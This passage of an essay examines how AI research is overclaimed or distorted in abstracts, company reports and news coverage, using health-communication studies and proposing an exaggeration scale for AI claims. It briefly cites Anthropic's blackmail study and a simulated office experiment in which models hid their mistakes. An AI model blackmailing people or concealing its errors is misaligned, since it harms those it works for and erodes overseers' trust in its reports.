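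Overclaiming can also make AI look worse than it is. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimated that 52.5% of abstracts of studies testing AI models generalize from results for particular models to AI as a whole. It gives the hypothetical example of a medical study that tests a small, older model without web search or extra reasoning and concludes that language models "fail at clinical diagnosis." A headline writer could not tell from the abstract that better models existed.

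The evidence about what companies choose to report is mixed. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked developers' reports on chemical and biological risks against a list of good reporting practices and found wide variation. Developers tended not to say what result would have changed their conclusions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared benchmarks for which developers publish their scores with benchmarks for which they don't. Models did only slightly better on the first kind, and the gap was not statistically significant evidence that developers were choosing flattering tests. That analysis pooled many models, though, and CAISI did find such a gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

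*AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined how language models in health were presented to the public in 21,773 news stories, research press releases, videos and Reddit posts from 2022 to 2024. The tone was generally positive and grew more so over time. When risks came up at all, they were mostly about wrong information, and few items explained that these models generate new text rather than look up answers. This is closer to NASA's kind of distortion than to a false causal claim, because each item may be accurate while the coverage as a whole omits something important.

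*The hype effect*, an experiment in which 622 Americans watched news videos about AI, found that exaggeration had little direct effect on how credible viewers found scientists. If that is generally true, a company can't rely on the risk to its reputation to keep its press office honest.

Individual words may matter less than editors think. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave most of their 815 American participants neutral articles in one of two versions. One version said that nobody fully understands how AI models "think," while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them." The wording made little or no difference to readers' views on questions such as whether people might lose control of AI, but articles that explicitly warned of catastrophe changed opinions substantially. An editor with limited time should probably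 question a researcher's main claim before a verb such as "thinks." However, the experiment tested only a single reading, and years of such language could have a larger effect.

### How far the health results apply to AI

The finding that probably applies best to AI is that reporters repeat the wording they are given. Reporters are as short of time when covering AI as when covering cancer, and AI papers are at least as hard to check. For example, several writers covering Anthropic's blackmail study took their numbers from the company's chart of five models. AI organizations also reach many readers directly through blogs and social media threads, where no journalist can restore a missing caveat.

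The health studies could use a peer-reviewed paper as their baseline. Even that was imperfect, since Bratton and colleagues found that about 40% of the observational papers they examined already made causal claims. At an AI company, the same team may write the paper, the blog post and the social media thread in the same week, without outside review. Comparing the three won't reveal an exaggeration they all share. A fair test would have to compare the announcement with the data, which often only the company has.

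The rates of exaggeration probably don't carry over at all. A university that publicizes a study of wine and cancer wants prestige, but has no wine to sell. An AI company reporting on its own model has more to gain from a flattering description, and more to lose if customers or regulators discover that it was false. These pressures could make its announcements more or less accurate than a university's.

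The finding that careful releases don't lose coverage should apply best to nonprofits and universities, which compete for reporters' attention much as the British press offices did. OpenAI and Anthropic can expect coverage of almost any major announcement, so they have even less need to exaggerate to get it. But a careful headline might impress fewer investors even if it gets just as much coverage, and none of the health studies measured the effect on investors.

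Researchers could adapt the Cardiff scale for AI. For the office experiment, the scale might run from "one model hid mistakes in a simulated office" through "AI models can hide mistakes" to "AI models hide their mistakes." Coders would also need a scale for reassuring claims, from "the new model hid no mistakes in these 200 tasks" to "the new model is honest."
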